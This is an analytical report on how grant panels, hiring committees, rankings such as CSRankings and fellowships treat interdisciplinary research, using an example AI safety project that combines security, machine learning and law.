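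*Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (Oxley, 2025), a study of novel proposals that draws on 75 panels and 82 interviews, suggests that competition adds to the difficulty. When few proposals can win, panellists tend to see their task as rejecting proposals and look for faults. Scoring instructions that describe a top proposal as faultless have a similar effect. A cross-field proposal is vulnerable to this because it gives specialists from several fields something to criticise.

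These observations show how a disadvantage can arise, but not how much each cause contributes. Oxley couldn't test whether the same proposal would fare better with a different panel, and the vivid exchanges may not be typical. Still, some panellists lowered scores for reasons that had little to do with quality, which makes it harder to attribute the whole Australian penalty to weak proposals.

### Changing criteria and panels

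Oxley recommends a separate criterion for interdisciplinarity, panels with varied expertise and experience of such research, and separate competitions for the most radical combinations. She describes a NordForsk panel that used that experience well. The outside reviewers had been extremely critical of a proposal's scientific quality. Two panellists argued that the reviewers had judged it from within single disciplines, and that a project this broad couldn't go as deep in each one. A third worried about the risk and suggested a score of 5 out of 7, and the panel settled on slightly more than 6.

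Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues tested whether better criteria help Dutch grant panels assess interdisciplinary proposals (*How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals*). They drew up questions about how a project integrates its fields, whether the applicant can carry it out and what scientific impact it might have. Members of an original grant panel then used these questions to reassess four proposals. The questions improved the discussion and showed that panellists meant different things by "interdisciplinary". Measures based on publications and citations were less useful, partly because the researchers and panellists worried about side effects.

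The test was small, and little was at stake because the proposals had already won funding, so it can't show that better criteria would get a proposal funded that an ordinary panel would reject. For the example proposal, though, a question about integration would at least make someone ask whether the hardware certificate and the statute define a changed model the same way.

A review panel with one specialist from each field may still be unable to assess a cross-field proposal well. Bammer argues in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* that discipline-based researchers may be ill-equipped to judge how a project plans to integrate its parts. In *‘Bias’ against interdisciplinary science ‘harms funding chances’* (Times Higher Education, 2025), Josefin Wangel, co-chair of a working group on research assessment, said that panels need people who have done interdisciplinary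 research themselves and warned that seeking consensus tends to favour conventional science. To counter this, a funder could let each panellist choose one proposal a year to fund despite the others' objections, though some bad proposals would also get through.

### No penalty without panels

Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, studied COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology), which funds research networks across countries. COST has no disciplinary panels and puts all proposals into one pool. Applicants name up to five research areas, which COST uses to find reviewers with matching expertise. The example team could name security, machine learning and law without choosing a main field.

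Seeber and colleagues studied 1,928 proposals in five calls between March 2015 and September 2017, with 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers. A proposal's degree of interdisciplinarity had a negligible and statistically insignificant effect on its score. The result did not vary with the scientific field or the reviewers' expertise, and the study found no evidence that reviewers were defending their disciplines' territory.

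COST's reviewers did not mark cross-field proposals down, even though such proposals are risky and hard to judge. This is evidence that those difficulties don't always make cross-field proposals do badly. The result also fits Oxley's account, in which some of the harm comes from assigning a proposal to one discipline's panel and from the discussion there.

But COST differs from the Australian programme in what it funds, as well as in having no panels. It pays for meetings and exchanges but for very little of the research itself, so reviewers may see a wide range of partners as a strength. A network also doesn't have to show that its members can build a working system together. Seeber leaves open whether the method would work for national funders, individual researchers or small teams. A funder could test this by sending the same proposals through both systems and comparing the rankings. Until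 someone does, the absence of panels is a plausible explanation for COST's result, but the kind of grant may matter as much.

### Better long-term funding in Britain

British data seem to show the opposite. In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) examined 44,419 grants that seven UK research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. Each council covers a group of disciplines, such as medicine, or engineering and the physical sciences. They classed researchers with grants from at least two councils as interdisciplinary and compared them with researchers funded by only one.

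They formed 709 pairs of lead researchers who had similar records between 2006 and 2010, including the number and size of their grants, the ranking of their institutions, their publications and their citations. From 2011 to 2018, the cross-council researchers won on average 0.23 more grants each than their partners, or about one extra grant for every four researchers. Their grants also ranked 3.35 percentile points higher in value among awards by the same council in the same year. Both differences were statistically significant but modest.

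The Australian and British findings can both be true. Bromham and colleagues followed proposals, including those that failed, while Sun and colleagues followed people who had already won grants and had no data on rejected proposals. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that cross-council researchers might have a lower success rate and make up for it by applying more often. At the Australian rates, it would take about five single-field proposals or seven highly interdisciplinary ones to win one grant on average. Researchers eligible at two councils also have more calls to apply to.

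Sun and colleagues think it more likely that interdisciplinary researchers gradually become better at attracting funding. They found that cross-council researchers have more collaborators and more often connect people who would otherwise have no link, which could help them hear of opportunities and assemble strong teams. Reviewers may also trust someone who has completed a cross-field project more than a graduate student who has the same idea but no such record.

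The study's definition of interdisciplinary probably also explains part of the difference. A statistician could win one grant for medical trials and another for pure statistics with proposals that each fit a single discipline, and never have to get a mixed proposal past a panel. The study also leaves out anyone who gave up before winning a grant. In Britain, most research council schemes require the lead applicant to hold a permanent post, so many people who struggled early in their careers never enter the data.

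The British data also allow a rough test for bias. If panels demand more from cross-field researchers, those who get through should produce better work on average than other grant holders. In a separate comparison of 958 pairs, the cross-council researchers' papers ranked three to four percentile points lower for citations, which suggests that panels had not held them to a higher standard. The test is weak because it counts only citations within five years, and some research suggests that interdisciplinary work takes longer to gain recognition. Many of the grants may also have been for ordinary single-field projects.

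The studies suggest that a cross-field proposal is somewhat less likely to be funded in a conventional competition, but that researchers who get through the early years can do well. For the example team, this means that an experienced professor who can withstand several rejections is in a much better position than three junior researchers who need the first grant to stay employed.

### Funding programmes for AI safety

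The several funders of AI safety work operate differently, and some don't use conventional review panels. Their calls for proposals change quickly, so a suitable category may have existed last year or may open next year.

#### The US National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports university research in most sciences. It normally asks outside researchers to review proposals, often in panels, and its programme officers then recommend which to fund. The findings about panels therefore apply most directly to the NSF. A single researcher can usually lead an NSF proposal without partners from other fields.

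In September 2026, Stone announced in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that NSF was merging and simplifying its funding calls. Calls for discovery research will support research within the disciplines of a single directorate, one of NSF's main divisions. Computer scientists and legal scholars have traditionally applied to different directorates, so this could make the example project harder to fund as a whole. But Stone also lists ambitious multidisciplinary research among NSF's aims. Separate translational programmes, sometimes with money from industry, will address the barriers to putting discoveries into use. A tool for regulators might suit those programmes better, although a company that helps fund it could be one the tool is meant to check.

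NSF and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, have also outlined a programme called AI Forge. Its three themes are making AI systems understandable, controlling them and making them robust to deliberate attack. The control theme is meant to produce verifiable evidence that a model behaves within limits, which is close to what the example project would provide. AI Forge therefore covers both alignment and security, but law is not one of its themes, and a team could work on one theme without touching the others. The agencies released the plan with a request for information, which is a way to collect outside views and not a call for proposals.

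NSF has much more money available for science as a whole. In one announcement, it released 12 funding notices worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational research. That total covers far more than AI, so it is a poor guide to how much a cross-field AI safety team could obtain.

NSF combines AI and security most clearly in a training programme, CyberAI scholarships. It will support up to 25 projects a year, with at most $2.5 million for each scholarship project and at most $500,000 for each project that improves how people prepare for jobs in AI and security. The programme could produce engineers who understand both fields, but it won't pay them to do research. An earlier NSF research programme on AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, dates from 2023. Its call is now archived, according to an NSF notice reproduced in the grants database Granted AI.

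#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from the institute and its partners, which included other governments, charities and AI companies. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some projects could also receive computing time. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, and the institute had announced 60 projects in eight countries.

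The Alignment Project lists an unusually wide range of disciplines, including cryptography, computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. Its expert advisers have included Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher, and Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer. The institute restates parts of the alignment problem as questions that a specialist in another field would recognise, and the project does not require joint applicants. A complexity theorist can therefore work on how a weak judge might check a stronger system's answers without first finding a partner in machine learning.

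This approach avoids much of the work of assembling a team, and it makes reviewing easier because a complexity theorist can judge a question in complexity theory. It suits problems that can be split cleanly by field, but the example project can't be, and legal scholarship isn't among the disciplines the Alignment Project set out to attract.

The institute's systemic safety grants are closer to policy. The scheme opened in October 2024 with £4 million for its first phase, out of a planned £8.5 million, and offered up to £200,000 per project. The institute ran it with the UK's engineering research council, and it focused on how society can withstand harms from AI, such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. A legal scholar and a security engineer could reasonably have applied together, but £200,000 would be a tight budget for both of them and the example project's hardware.

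#### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a private funder and one of the largest in AI safety. Its staff investigate proposals and decide which to recommend, consulting outsiders when they want advice. No disciplinary panel averages the scores. This removes some of the problems Oxley observed, but it makes applicants depend heavily on the judgement and interests of a few people. If those staff don't see why a project matters, the applicant may have no other funder of similar size to approach.

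In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The call listed 21 research areas, including attacks on language models, methods for detecting deception and ways to understand a model's internal workings. It covered both alignment and a good deal of AI security. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of up to 300 words, so a team could learn whether its idea was eligible before writing a long proposal.

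A separate call on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, covered technical AI governance and law, among other subjects. The whole example project could have fitted there, because checking a deployed model is technical governance and interpreting a statute is law. However, the call didn't require a technical researcher and a lawyer to apply together, so it could equally have funded a technical project and a legal project with no contact between them. A team whose project had a strong alignment component would still have had to choose between the two calls.

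#### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, takes a more technical approach. Its 2026 call supported research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from advanced AI, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. One of the call's three aims was to explain why models still learn the wrong goals despite current safety methods. The projects featured in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include work on deception, the safety of systems with many agents, and benchmarks for AI agents and cybersecurity.

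An alignment researcher and a security engineer could both work within that programme. A lawyer could advise them, but the legal question would have to support a technical result, much as it would in a paper for NeurIPS's main track.

Of these funders' programmes, only Coefficient Giving's governance call was clearly broad enough for the whole example project, and none required a team to combine security, alignment and policy. But Coefficient Giving and the UK institute have put substantial money into work that combines two fields, so AI safety funders do not simply ignore cross-field work. To learn whether they penalise it, a researcher would need the rejected proposals, as Bromham and colleagues had in Australia, and a description of the fields each proposal combined.

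### The genome project's reserved fund

A funder can also set aside part of its budget for work that would otherwise lose to other proposals. The best-known example is the programme on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. James Watson, who led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) part of the project, announced in 1988 that some of the money should go to these issues. The programme began in 1990 with about 3% of the NIH genome budget. The share later rose to 5%, which a 1993 law made the minimum.

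The reserve protected this work from direct competition with laboratories. A lawyer who studied whether insurers might misuse genetic tests didn't have to persuade a panel of biologists that the study deserved money more than a faster sequencing machine did. The programme paid for research on privacy, genetic discrimination and informed consent, and helped create a community of scholars who understood genetics. Its working group also made recommendations on genetic discrimination in insurance and employment, a subject Congress addressed in a 2008 law.

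Critics complained that the money had created a separate field. Many of the scholars had their own grants, meetings and journals, and geneticists could carry on without reading their work. Some critics also doubted that researchers who depended on the genome project for money would question it strongly, while others thought the programme produced too many papers and too little usable policy. These criticisms conflict, because closer work with the laboratories might have made the research more useful but could also have made the scholars less independent.

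From 2004 the institutes funded centres of excellence that brought together researchers from several disciplines to work on such questions. This answered part of the criticism, because the money now supported joint work as well as individual scholars. The centres could find lawyers who knew genetics partly because the main programme's earlier grants had allowed people to specialise.

An AI safety funder that wanted more legal work would face the same choice. Five per cent of a £27 million fund is £1.35 million, enough for six grants of £200,000. If the money went only to lawyers, it would probably produce six careful legal studies, and engineers might go on using their own definitions of "the same model". The funder could instead require a lawyer and an engineer to lead each project together, but it would then have to watch for teams that add a lawyer's name to win the money and never ask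 for the lawyer's opinion. To guard against this, it could release the second half of each grant only after both leaders have signed a shared definition of what their test is meant to detect.

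## How hiring and promotion count cross-field work

Nobody seems to have studied how academic hiring and promotion committees treat AI safety researchers, so the best evidence comes from biomedicine, American research centres that work with industry, and Italian universities.

### How a computer science department hires

A department usually chooses the areas where it needs people, then advertises for someone in a field such as security or machine learning. A committee drawn mostly from that area may have to sort hundreds of applications within a few weeks. It looks first at publication lists, and recognising a famous conference is quicker than reading a paper from an unfamiliar one. The committee then reads reference letters for the stronger candidates and invites a few to give a talk before the department chooses. In the United States, a new professor typically faces a tenure review about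 six years later, when the department asks outside professors for new reference letters.

Hiring by research area puts the engineer who helped write the example paper on checking deployed models at a disadvantage. A security committee may wonder why the candidate spent months on a statute, while a machine-learning committee may see the candidate as a hardware specialist. Recommendation letters can make this worse, because an expert on sealed processors can praise the hardware but not the legal definition of "the same model", so an honest letter may cover only a third of the work. Some departments will still like a candidate who can teach two subjects.

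Some departments write down which venues they accept. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* lists journals and conferences by area and marks the conferences that appear in CSRankings, a popular ranking of computer science departments. Its list is longer than the ranking's and includes journals, so a department can use the ranking as a guide without relying on it entirely.

### What CSRankings counts

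*Computer Science Rankings* (CSRankings) scores departments by their professors' papers at selected conferences. In July 2026, it listed CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS under computer security; NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the data-mining conference KDD under machine learning; and AAAI and IJCAI as the main conferences under general AI. It labelled seven areas interdisciplinary, including robotics, economics and computation, and human-computer interaction. None of the seven covered law or policy, and the ranking left out FAccT, AIES, SaTML and IASEAI, the conferences most open to cross-field work.

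Each paper counts once, and its authors share the credit equally. If the example paper's engineer and machine-learning researcher work in the same computer science department, and the lawyer works in a law school, the department would receive the following credit.

| Where the work appears | Area credited | Credit to the department |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper at USENIX Security | Computer security | 0.67 |
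| Whole paper at NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.67 |
| Whole paper at FAccT, AIES, SaTML or IASEAI | None | 0 |
| Whole paper in a law review | None | 0 |
| Three single-author papers, at USENIX Security, at NeurIPS and in a law review | Security and machine learning | 2.00 |

Splitting the work into three papers triples the department's credit, even if the papers use conflicting definitions. If all three people co-author all three papers, the department still gets 1.33, twice its credit for a single combined paper.

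The university loses the lawyer's third only because of the lawyer's position there. CSRankings' *FAQ* allows tenure-track professors from any department to count if they can advise doctoral students in computer science, so a university that gave the lawyer this right could claim the full point. The FAQ also explains that the ranking draws on a bibliography that doesn't index *Science*, *Nature* or *PNAS*, so papers in those journals earn nothing.

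New conferences have difficulty getting onto the CSRankings list because at least 50 leading US research universities must have published at a venue before it can qualify, Fournier-Viger reports in *Some shortcomings of CSRankings*. Fournier-Viger complains that this pushes researchers towards big, established conferences and away from smaller ones that may suit their work better. *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), a blog post by a cryptography specialist, argues that people who do two kinds of work have an incentive to stick with whichever scores higher.

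These incentives apply to departments, and their effect on individual careers is less certain. A department that wants to climb CSRankings has a reason to prefer candidates who publish at the listed conferences, but it is unknown how many departments act on this. The ranking is mainly for prospective graduate students, and a sensible committee reads a finalist's papers wherever they appeared.

A committee that counts papers at listed conferences without adjusting for effort favours people from areas where papers take less work, whether or not those people work across fields. Luo (2025) compares the average effort behind a top-conference paper in 27 areas of computer science, partly to help committees evaluate candidates.

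### Law and public policy schools

American law schools usually judge candidates on a few long articles, many with a single author. The prestige of the law review matters much as the name of a conference does in computer science. The lawyer on the example paper would be one of three authors on a 13-page paper at a security conference, and few colleagues could tell how much the lawyer contributed. Colleagues could far more easily assess a separate article on when a changed model becomes a new one.

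HeinOnline, a database best known for its law journals, ranks law schools by scholarly impact and bases its subject headings partly on law professors' interests. A lawyer's paper at USENIX Security would probably do little for a school's rank in HeinOnline, and a law review article does nothing for a department's rank in CSRankings.

Public policy schools are likely to be more welcoming, because they already employ economists, political scientists, lawyers and some engineers. Many also value advice to governments, which a computer science department may treat as public service rather than research. However, an economist at a policy school often still needs publications that other economists respect. *Interdisciplinarity dilemma* points out that institutions use journal rankings for individual fields when they hire and allocate funds, which makes work across fields risky. A policy school might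 appoint the example paper's lawyer or engineer more readily than a law school or computer science department would, but it has fewer posts and may lack the laboratory or doctoral students the engineer needs.

### Fewer papers, more citations

Combining distant fields appears to slow researchers down. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) examined about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at 52 American research centres that work with industry, and scored each article's references with the same integration index as Xiang and colleagues. In their revised 2017 version, as summarised in Leahey's *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (2018), an increase of 0.10 in a scientist's score went with 9.6% fewer papers over a career and 6.2% more citations.

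In the 2015 draft, whose estimates differ a little, a scientist at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity published 24 papers and received 297 citations, while one at the 20th percentile published 26 and received 253. This comparison leaves out the citations a scientist loses by writing fewer papers. When the team included them, the overall effect of interdisciplinarity on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more very successful papers and more that nobody noticed.

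Leahey and her colleagues found little sign that reviewers caused the lower output. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer under review. The delay seemed to arise earlier, while people were learning and working together. The penalty was smaller for teams that had already published together, and it appeared only when the fields were dissimilar. Scientists who wrote separate papers in different fields published more than others. The example paper's authors would therefore lose output by combining security, machine learning and law in one paper, and could avoid this by writing three separate papers.

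Leahey and David McBee also interviewed 18 humanities scholars who had trained in a second field after getting tenure. About three-quarters said cross-field work took more time. A philosopher who was learning law described the reading as bewildering and said "there isn't enough time in the day to read it all".

### Shorter careers in biomedicine

The most interdisciplinary young researchers in biomedicine tend to stop publishing early. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, followed 154,021 people who received biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They gave each person a starting score based on how many of the references in their papers from around the time of the doctorate went to other disciplines. They treated a career as over when someone published nothing for five years.

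Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped by year 8. Among those between the 10th and 75th percentiles from the top, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped sooner than this middle group, so a moderate mix of fields was the safest start. The top 1% is only about 1,540 people, and a typical cross-field researcher may be more like the middle group.

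Year 8 is close to when someone who has held a temporary research post comes up for tenure, and Berkes and colleagues suggest that promotion criteria are partly to blame. Their data can't confirm this because they record publications, not jobs, and so don't distinguish someone who left for a well-paid industry post from someone a university dismissed. The records come from PubMed, a biomedical database, so a biologist who moved into computer science or law might keep publishing in journals it doesn't cover and still appear to have stopped. This error would affect the most interdisciplinary researchers most.

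Poor work is unlikely to explain the shorter careers, because interdisciplinary papers in the study were less likely to fall in the bottom quarter for citations. This seems to conflict with Leahey and colleagues' finding of more failures, but the samples and definitions differ. About two-thirds of the biomedical advantage also came from comparison with papers that cited nothing outside their own discipline.

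People who started with broad interests became more specialised in the first years after graduation, while specialists gradually broadened. A researcher who wants to work across fields may therefore do better to establish a reputation in one first. If many people do this, work on cross-field problems will be delayed until they reach mid-career.

### Italy's national qualification

Italy's qualification system provides some evidence of how committees judge candidates, which studies of output and survival cannot show. Since a 2010 reform, researchers must qualify in a legally defined discipline before applying for posts as associate or full professors at public universities. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 55,497 applications from the 2012 round, in 174 disciplines. Five professors judged each application, and a candidate needed four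 votes to qualify. About 43% of applications succeeded.

The team measured a candidate's fit by the share of their articles in journals where the discipline's senior professors also published. It measured past performance by the combined citation ratings of the journals in which the candidate had published. Among weaker candidates, those with a good fit had a predicted 31% chance of success and those with a poor fit had 21%, a relative drop of about 32%. Among stronger candidates, the figures were 75% and 38%, a relative drop of about 49%.

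A strong record did not reduce the penalty for unusual candidates, as it should have if panels were simply unsure whether they were any good. Fini and colleagues conclude that professors were also protecting the boundaries of their discipline, because a successful outsider has more power to change it. The pattern was stronger in small disciplines, in those with distinctive journals, and on panels whose members were typical of their field. It persisted when the team counted only articles in the discipline's own journals. Panels with broader publication records imposed a smaller penalty, which suggests that difficulty in judging the work also played a part. The team could not rule out personal rivalry as a cause.

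A strong record still raised poorly fitting candidates' chance of success from 21% to 38%, above the 31% for weak candidates with a good fit. But the measure of fit doesn't separate people who combine several fields from specialists who apply in the wrong one, because both score low. Candidates could apply in several disciplines and submitted an average of almost one and a half applications each. Some of the low scores therefore probably belong to specialists who applied in a neighbouring discipline, such as a pure astrophysicist applying in applied physics, and rejecting them doesn't penalise interdisciplinary work.

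### A security researcher who turns to alignment

In *Nature* in 2025, Hill and co-authors described a "pivot penalty", in which researchers' new work has less impact the further they move from their earlier subjects. The study covered 26 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, according to FQxI's article *Risky Business*. A review published by The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public evaluations of research, praised the study's data and breadth. The reviewer was concerned that the study included too little about the benefits of changing subject, that it measured distance by journals instead of fields, and that the timing of rewards or changing journal preferences might explain part of the result.

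This is the most relevant finding for a security researcher who takes up alignment alone, though the size of the move depends on the topic. A researcher who goes from studying attacks on language models to studying how models deceive their overseers will keep many of the same references, methods and readers, while one who goes from hardware security to learning theory will keep very few. Even a real penalty may be worth accepting if the new problem matters more, since citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not how much good it does.

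The Italian result is relevant if the same person applies for a machine-learning post with a list of security papers. That applicant would be a strong candidate with a poor fit, the kind that suffered the largest penalty in Italy. But an American department has more freedom than an Italian panel and may have decided that it wants such a person. The findings on output apply if the researcher keeps working in both fields and writes joint papers. The biomedical findings provide little evidence about an established professor who changes direction, because they concern people who were already unusual when they finished their doctorates.

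All of this involves some guesswork, because the studies by Leahey, Berkes and Fini rely on journal articles, which count for less in computer science. AI research also changes so quickly that experience in an older subject may lose value faster than in biology, in which case researchers would lose less by leaving that subject.

### Credit per month of work

A simple formula shows how these disadvantages combine. Let p be the chance that a venue accepts a paper, s the share of the paper that the author's department counts, and m the months of work. Then

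credit per month = p × s / m.

Suppose a one-field paper takes 12 months, has a 0.65 chance of acceptance and counts in full. Its expected credit per month is 0.65 × 1 / 12 = 0.054. If a cross-field paper takes 18 months, has a 0.45 chance of acceptance and counts for half, its expected credit per month is 0.45 × 0.5 / 18 = 0.0125, less than a quarter as much. These numbers are invented, and the acceptance chances come from the example of three voting reviewers.

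If the department counted the whole cross-field paper, its credit would double to 0.025. Equal treatment by reviewers would multiply the original figure by 1.44, and finishing in 12 months would multiply it by 1.5, so the department's share has the largest effect of the three. But even with full credit from the department, the cross-field paper would earn less than half as much as the one-field paper, because the other two factors together make a 2.16-fold difference.

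The evidence suggests that those two terms are less severe than in the example. The acceptance penalty at the physics journals was about one percentage point, and writing 24 papers instead of 26 means taking 13 months per paper instead of 12. With a 0.64 chance of acceptance and 13 months of work, a fully counted cross-field paper earns 0.049, about 91% of the one-field figure. If the department counts half of it, it earns 0.025. On these numbers, nearly all of the disadvantage comes from the share the department counts, and there is no good measurement of that share. Work that joins law to computer science may well take longer than the combinations in Leahey's sample, so 13 months could be too low.

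The formula doesn't account for resubmitting a rejected paper to another venue, or for the time a team should save on its second joint paper. It also treats all accepted papers as equal, although one famous paper can get someone a job. Suppose a specialist writes four papers, each with a 5% chance of becoming well known, and a cross-field researcher writes two, each with a 12% chance. The specialist has a 19% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴) and the cross-field researcher has a 23% chance (1 − 0.88²). A committee that counts papers would choose the specialist, but one that looks for a single outstanding result might choose the cross-field researcher.

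### Many authors and the junior author's risk

CSRankings divides credit for a paper equally among its authors, but hiring committees rarely do. In machine learning and much of security, they assume that the first author did most of the work and that the last author led the group. Cryptographers and theorists often list names alphabetically, and many law professors write alone, so a committee from one field can easily misjudge an author's contribution to a paper from another.

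If the example paper's engineer, machine-learning researcher and lawyer are all looking for jobs, each needs a leading role that a committee in their own field will recognise, but only one of them can be first author. A note that two authors contributed equally helps somewhat, but people still refer to the paper by the first author's name. The problem is worse for larger teams. The second paper by Longpre and colleagues, on reporting flaws, had more than thirty authors, so under the CSRankings rule each would receive about a thirtieth of a point at most. Someone who wrote a minor technical paper alone would receive thirty times as much.

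Junior authors have the most to lose. An 18-month project takes up nearly a third of a five-year doctorate, and a student may finish with only three or four papers. If the project fails, the student has a visible gap in their publication record just before applying for jobs. A professor with ten projects loses a tenth of the year's work if one fails, and keeps their job. The professor's colleagues also know what work it took to be a middle author on an unusual paper, whereas the student is judged by strangers reading a list of publications.

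Researchers seem to take more risks after tenure. Dashun Wang of Northwestern University found that professors in subjects such as mathematics and economics publish less after tenure because they have branched out, according to FQxI. This fits the pattern of biomedical specialists gradually broadening their work, but older researchers also have more contacts and experience, and would probably broaden somewhat even if their incentives stayed the same.

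### Joint appointments and hiring by problem

A joint appointment gives one person a post in two departments, such as computer science and law. Both departments can provide students, colleagues and salary, and each knows that work in the other field is part of the job. But the person may also have two sets of meetings and two departments that each expect a full publication record. Leahey and colleagues cite a study in which Stanford professors became less productive after taking joint appointments. That might reflect extra duties or the normal slowdown from starting harder work, and a count of papers can't show whether the work became more valuable.

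Universities can reduce the danger by naming one department to run the tenure review and agreeing in writing, before the person starts, what will count. For the engineer on the example paper, the agreement might count FAccT papers equally with USENIX Security papers and require at least one outside letter from a lawyer. Informal promises are less reliable because the people who made them may have left by the time of the review.

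A university can also hire for a problem, such as verifying what AI companies deploy, and have a committee from several departments choose among engineers, statisticians and lawyers. Some universities fill several such posts together, a practice called cluster hiring. This could suit cross-field safety work because the new colleagues would have time to write several papers together, and repeated collaboration reduced the loss of output in Leahey's data. But each person would usually still belong to an ordinary department and face its tenure committee.

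There is little evidence that such reorganisations change what people publish. Berkes and colleagues cite research finding that universities' commitment to interdisciplinary work strongly affected grant applications but had no apparent effect on how interdisciplinary the publications were. Leahey and colleagues found that joining a research centre neither reduced the drawbacks of interdisciplinary work nor increased its benefits. The US National Academies have collected examples of universities' strategies for bringing fields together, but these can't show how often the same strategies fail.

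Changing the list of accepted venues would be cheaper than creating posts. A department with its own list could add FAccT or SaTML at its next meeting, which would raise s in the formula from zero to one for papers published there. But the change would only count within that university, and young researchers apply to dozens of departments and can't know which will have made the same change.

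## Fellowships and joint teams that recruit across fields

Researchers who expect a poor reception from a one-field hiring committee can look for jobs that don't depend on one. Some organisations offer fellowships that pay people to spend a few months or years learning a second field. Others employ specialists from several fields on one team with a shared task. The engineer behind the example paper, which is about checking that a deployed model is the one that passed its tests, could use a fellowship to learn how regulators define a modified model, or could ask a lawyer on a joint team.

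### Five fellowships

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. It accepts adults of any background, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience and policy professionals who understand the technology well enough to work with it. Applicants choose from seven tracks, including empirical research, systems security, and policy and governance. They then apply to "streams" within a track, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda (MATS, *Autumn 2026*).

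GovAI, a research organisation based in London, studies how governments and companies should manage AI. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* has no degree requirement and lists cybersecurity, computer science, economics and political science among the useful backgrounds. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then choose a topic with a supervisor.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its fellows have included engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors, and the host organisation directs their work, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). Placements last one to two years, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

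The PIBBSS fellowship recruits people who study complex or intelligent behaviour, such as neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, economists and political theorists, and pairs them with AI safety mentors. The organisation that runs it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept its old name.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a fellowship with an AI security stream. Applicants must program well in Python but don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

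| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Supervision | Must one project combine fields? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Mentor and research manager | No |
| GovAI, London | 3 months | £12,000 in total | Supervisor from GovAI or its network | No |
| Horizon | 1–2 years | Salary of $78,000 to more than $190,000 | Host organisation | No |
| PIBBSS, summer 2026 | 3 months | $4,000 a month, plus housing support | AI safety mentor | Yes |
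| Anthropic, AI security | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Anthropic researchers | No |

Anthropic's stipend is about $16,700 a month, more than four times what PIBBSS pays before housing support. Horizon's middle salary of $130,000 is about $10,800 a month, and fellows also receive $17,000 towards benefits. GovAI pays $21,000 for three months in Washington, more than it pays in London, but its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States.

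Pay probably affects who can afford to change fields. A recent graduate can live on a modest stipend for a summer, but people who already have expertise to contribute from another field, such as a security engineer or lawyer with ten years' experience, would usually give up a much larger salary.

### Combining fields within a project

PIBBSS is the only one of the five that requires a fellow's project to combine fields. Each fellow applies their own subject to alignment, so an economist might use ideas about incentives to study how AI agents bargain. The organisers say they are "skeptical of 'interdisciplinary for the sake of it'" and want a specific reason to think a subject will help.

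Even so, many PIBBSS projects would not help with problems like the one in the example paper. A neuroscientist who studies how a model represents its goals combines neuroscience with alignment, but the work may not involve security or policy. Political theorists and economists are more likely to connect alignment with policy. PIBBSS says the winter programme in Cape Town, which began in November 2026, also invited applicants from linguistics, media studies and other humanities.

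GovAI lets fellows choose whether to work across fields. A lawyer could spend three months studying when a changed model needs a new safety test, with a supervisor who understands the technology, or could write about export controls without speaking to an engineer. GovAI's researchers do produce cross-field work. GovAI (2026) lists the framework for investigating incidents with AI agents among its 2025 research, and GovAI staff contributed to the paper on reporting flaws by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues.

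Another GovAI paper from that year, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, points out that alignment techniques alone can't assure other people that somebody will be held responsible for an agent's illegal acts. It proposes protocols, perhaps built on existing login systems, that tie an agent to an identifiable user. The proposal needs computer science to make the link reliable and law to decide what the user is liable for. But the paper has eight authors, including permanent staff and outside professors, so it is weak evidence of what one fellow can do in three months.

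At MATS, people from different fields mostly work separately. One autumn 2026 stream built tests of defensive cybersecurity, with a direction set by its mentors, while another studied AI forecasting and governance. Fellows may collaborate with others in their own stream. The example paper's engineer, machine-learning researcher and lawyer could therefore all be accepted and still spend the programme on three unrelated projects. Some streams do cover more than one field. Anthropic's mentors, for example, offer projects on both alignment and security, and several mentors may supervise the same project.

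Anthropic's own fellowship separates the fields more. For January 2027, USC Viterbi lists one track each for AI safety, AI security, and economics and policy, and two on machine-learning systems and training. A security fellow may meet a policy fellow, but the tracks don't require them to share a project.

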